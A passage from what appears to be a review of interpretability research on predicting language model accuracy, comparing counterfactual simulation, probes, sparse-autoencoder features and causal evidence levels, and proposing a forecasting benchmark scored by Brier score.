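Their algorithm for the indirect object task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the correct name comes first or second. They first searched for a pattern of activity that carries this variable, using sentences that the model completed correctly. To judge the model's answer to a new sentence, they used counterfactual simulation, which copies the pattern's activity from the new sentence into a series of old ones. If the new sentence has the value "first", the model should complete each old sentence with that sentence's own first name, even where the second was correct. The score is the share of swaps that work, much like interchange intervention accuracy but for one new sentence at a time. A low score suggests that the model did not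 compute the variable properly for the new sentence, so its answer is less trustworthy.

The other method, value probing, takes less computation. It trains a classifier to tell "first" from "second" using the same pattern of activity, and the score is the probability of the likelier value. A pattern that the classifier gives a 98 per cent probability of being "first" scores 0.98, and an ambiguous one scores little more than 0.5.

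Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. The first was confidence, the model's probability for its own answer, and the second was a probe trained to separate right from wrong answers using activity at the last token of the prompt. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

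They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer. The table shows one change for each task, with the best of several versions of the confidence score.

| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object: new language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
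| RAVEL: new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP: new wording | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten prompt changes tested. The probe's result on PriceTag shows why unfamiliar prompts make a better test. On familiar prompts, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, but the probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed. The probe had apparently learned signs of error tied to the original wording.

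Value probing performed less well than the paper's abstract suggests. It scored below the best baseline on six of the ten changes, though in one case the margin was negligible. It averaged 0.745, compared with 0.723 for the simplest confidence score. The advantage therefore depends heavily on how researchers use the variable, as well as on whether they find it.

In a cleaner comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the probe for right and wrong answers in three places, changing only the activity it used. Averaged over the ten changes, it scored 0.68 on activity unrelated to the algorithm's variables, 0.71 at the last token and 0.78 on the variables themselves. Most of the gain over the last token came from the indirect object task and RAVEL. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the scores for the last token and the variables were almost identical, presumably because the variable was at the last token.

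Geiger and colleagues take these results to mean that the model answers correctly when it fits a new input to an algorithm it already has. This is plausible for PriceTag, where numbers are compared the same way in dollars and lira. Someone who knew only the algorithm would predict that the currency makes no difference, and would miss the errors. The successful forecasts also relied on a test of whether the network was carrying out the algorithm on each prompt.

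To use this method, researchers have to know the algorithm beforehand and run the model on the prompt, so they cannot forecast performance on a task the model has not yet been run on. They also need the variable's correct value to score the swaps. They can infer this value from the prompt or from the model's answer, but anyone who can infer it from an indirect object sentence already knows the right name and does not need an estimate. For free-form answers, they also need a rule for extracting the answer from the text. Without one, counterfactual simulation scored only 0.624 on the new currency format, no better than the baselines.

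A high score for causal abstraction does not guarantee good predictions. Patterns that passed the swapping test more often usually predicted correctness better, but this stopped being true near a perfect score. Some patterns in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. A forecaster should therefore look for the step at which the model goes wrong, which may not be the easiest to find.

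### Features on unfamiliar text

Features might be a good basis for prediction, because a feature for a general property should keep its meaning when the wording changes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a small number of active features. This one had about 131,000 features, of which roughly 114 were active at a time. The researchers trained probes on these features and used logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, as a baseline.

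The probes were trained on ordinary text and tested on eight altered datasets. Three were in a different language, three had names spelled differently or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters, and two were difficult versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. The baseline generalised better than the probes that used features.

The probes classified properties of the text, such as whether it was grammatical, rather than predicting what the model would do with it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about forecasting behaviour. The researchers also did not select features for their causal role in a task, which Huang and colleagues' results suggest matters. A feature that the model uses to reach its answer might have done better. The experiment does show that features people can name are not automatically more stable than unnamed patterns.

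### What each kind of evidence supports

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains such failures with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The paper's example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association: activity in a layer predicts which prompts the model refuses | Researchers can read refusal from that layer | Whether the layer helps to cause refusal |
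| Intervention: changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change works under the tested conditions | Whether it works against new kinds of jailbreak |
| Counterfactual: a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | A claim about that one run | Whether it holds for other prompts |

None of the three levels supports a forecast about new inputs on its own. Researchers also need a reason to think that whatever produced the result will stay the same. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method that learns from these texts can't tell which of the two a pattern of activity stands for. Both interpretations fit every text in the sample, but they lead to different predictions about an angry review of a film that the other reviewers liked.

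Sun intervened by ablating connections, but the link between circuit stability and accuracy is an association. To show that stability improves accuracy, someone would have to change the stability and keep the rest of the prompt the same. McCoy and colleagues varied how probable the right answer was, so they have good evidence that probability affects accuracy. They did not vary the training objective, and comparing o1 with GPT-4 can't isolate its effect because the models differ in too many other ways. Huang and colleagues have the best basis for their forecasts because they repeat the intervention with activity from each new prompt, so they don't have to assume that the variable is still there.

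Joshi and colleagues say that researchers mostly can't verify counterfactual claims without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt and change only one pattern of activity, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. It is harder to know what the pattern stands for, and running the network again does not solve that problem.

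### A different task with the same weights

The training objective also helps researchers predict behaviour on different tasks. McCoy and colleagues used it to predict that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. When GPT-4 had to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, it correctly gave 622.4. When it had to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. Its accuracy in translating sentences into Pig Latin, a children's word game, was 42 per cent for the most common form and 23 per cent for a rare one.

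The preview version of o1 at first did about equally well on common and rare tasks. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. When the words to be sorted all began with the letter i, the model did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. They also compared a cipher that moves letters 13 places, which is common on the internet, with one that moves them 12. Accuracy was similar for the most probable answers, but for the others it was higher with the common cipher.

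These forecasts need only an estimate of how common a task is. They cannot distinguish between two rare tasks when the model has a reusable method for one but not the other. Knowing the model's algorithmic primitives should help in such cases. Lippl and colleagues showed that a vector from one task could steer a model on another, but they did not predict which new tasks the model would solve.

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, propose several measurements that could help predict behaviour on new tasks. A "primitive reuse index" would measure how often a primitive appears in unrelated families of tasks. Another measure, "transfer-as-recomposition", would keep the set of primitives fixed while changing the environment or how the primitives must combine. For example, a game-playing system that can search, interact and verify might cope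 with an underwater world by replacing walking with swimming. A third measure would test solutions with more steps than any in training.

They have not yet applied these measures to a model, and they give no formula for the index. A simple version would be

reuse = task families in which the primitive does the same job ÷ task families tested.

A nearest-neighbour step that did the same job in six of ten families would score 0.6. The index has to require the same job, because counting appearances alone would give a perfect score to every component that Li and Subramani found in all six of their task circuits. Momennejad and Raileanu also want researchers to check that ablating a primitive causes the expected failures and that moving it to another context has the expected effect. Even with these checks, the index would describe tasks that researchers had already studied. To test it as a predictor,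 they would have to measure reuse in some families and forecast performance in others.

### After further training

Forecasts about fine-tuning need more information, because they depend on how the network learns as well as what it does now. Geiger and colleagues make this point about causal explanations in general. Morrison and colleagues' transfer profiles are so far the most direct attempt to connect an algorithm with learning speed, but Sager and colleagues trained networks that used the same algorithm and still learned at different speeds.

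*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of whether a model that has practised separate skills can then combine them. The tasks used operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then require the model to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

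Training on single steps often improved performance on those steps but did not reliably help with the combined tasks. Training on combined tasks improved performance on them and preserved or improved performance on single steps. The gap was largest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to merge. On these tasks, models trained on single steps performed those steps almost perfectly, but their performance on the combined task soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew longer.

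Part of this could come from small errors adding up. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete 30 steps correctly only about 21 per cent of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). He, Li and colleagues also point out that earlier steps can produce situations that never came up while the model was practising single steps. Forecasting performance on a combined task therefore requires knowing which primitives a model has, how reliable each one is, and whether each still works on the output of the others. However, these researchers defined the skills by the tasks and did not look for them inside the networks, so a forecast from primitive vectors might do better.

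### A head-to-head test

A direct comparison would assign one team to each level and have every team study the same models. The models should have open weights and come from several families. They should include pairs with the same training objective that solve a task by different algorithms, because a forecast based on the objective would be the same for both models in a pair. Small networks with hand-built algorithms would show whether each team's method works when the answer is known.

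Every team would get the same development tasks, number of prompts and computing budget. A separate group would choose the held-out tasks and keep them secret until the teams had submitted their descriptions of the models. Geiger and colleagues note that people often have only a vague idea of what belongs to a task, so the group choosing the tasks should also decide in advance which held-out cases are new inputs and which are different tasks. For three-digit addition, eight-digit sums could count as new inputs and addition in base 8 as a different task. In a third part of the test, the teams would forecast how many fine-tuning steps each model would need to reach 90 per cent accuracy on a new task, under a learning rule that everyone knew beforehand.

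The forecasts have to be specific enough to fail. These are examples for eight-digit sums:

| Basis of the forecast | Possible forecast | Needs activity on the new sums? |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Wrong answers will tend to be more common numbers than the right ones | No |
| Algorithm: column addition | Accuracy will fall with the number of carries, and many errors will be one too low in a single digit | No |
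| Circuit | Accuracy will fall most at the lengths where different connections become important | Yes |
| Algorithm's variables | The model will fail when a swap of the carried digit does not have its usual effect | Yes |
| Behaviour only | Accuracy will continue the decline seen between three and five digits | No |

The last column matters because a team that can observe a model as it runs has a large advantage over one that must forecast beforehand. The test should therefore have two rounds. In the first, the teams submit their forecasts before anyone runs the models on the held-out tasks. The baseline is a statistical model that uses only the accuracy on the development prompts and simple facts about the new ones, such as length and word frequency. In the second round, the teams can use the network's activity on each new prompt, and the baseline can also use the network's confidence in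 its answer.

Each team would give a probability p that the model gets a prompt right. A standard way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the model is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. A level would be useful to the extent that its score was lower than the baseline's. The organisers should also combine the levels' forecasts and see how much worse the combination becomes without each one, since a weak forecast can still contain information that the others lack.

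The organisers should score the levels by task rather than by prompt. A thousand sums are still one task, and a level could do well on one task by luck, so the test would need dozens of held-out tasks. The organisers could also test each team's description of one model on another model. If it predicted the second model's answers equally well, it would probably contain general facts about the task and little about either network. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind, using probes that predicted language models' sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. The probes did worse on other models than on the ones they were trained on, which suggests that they had learned something specific to each model.
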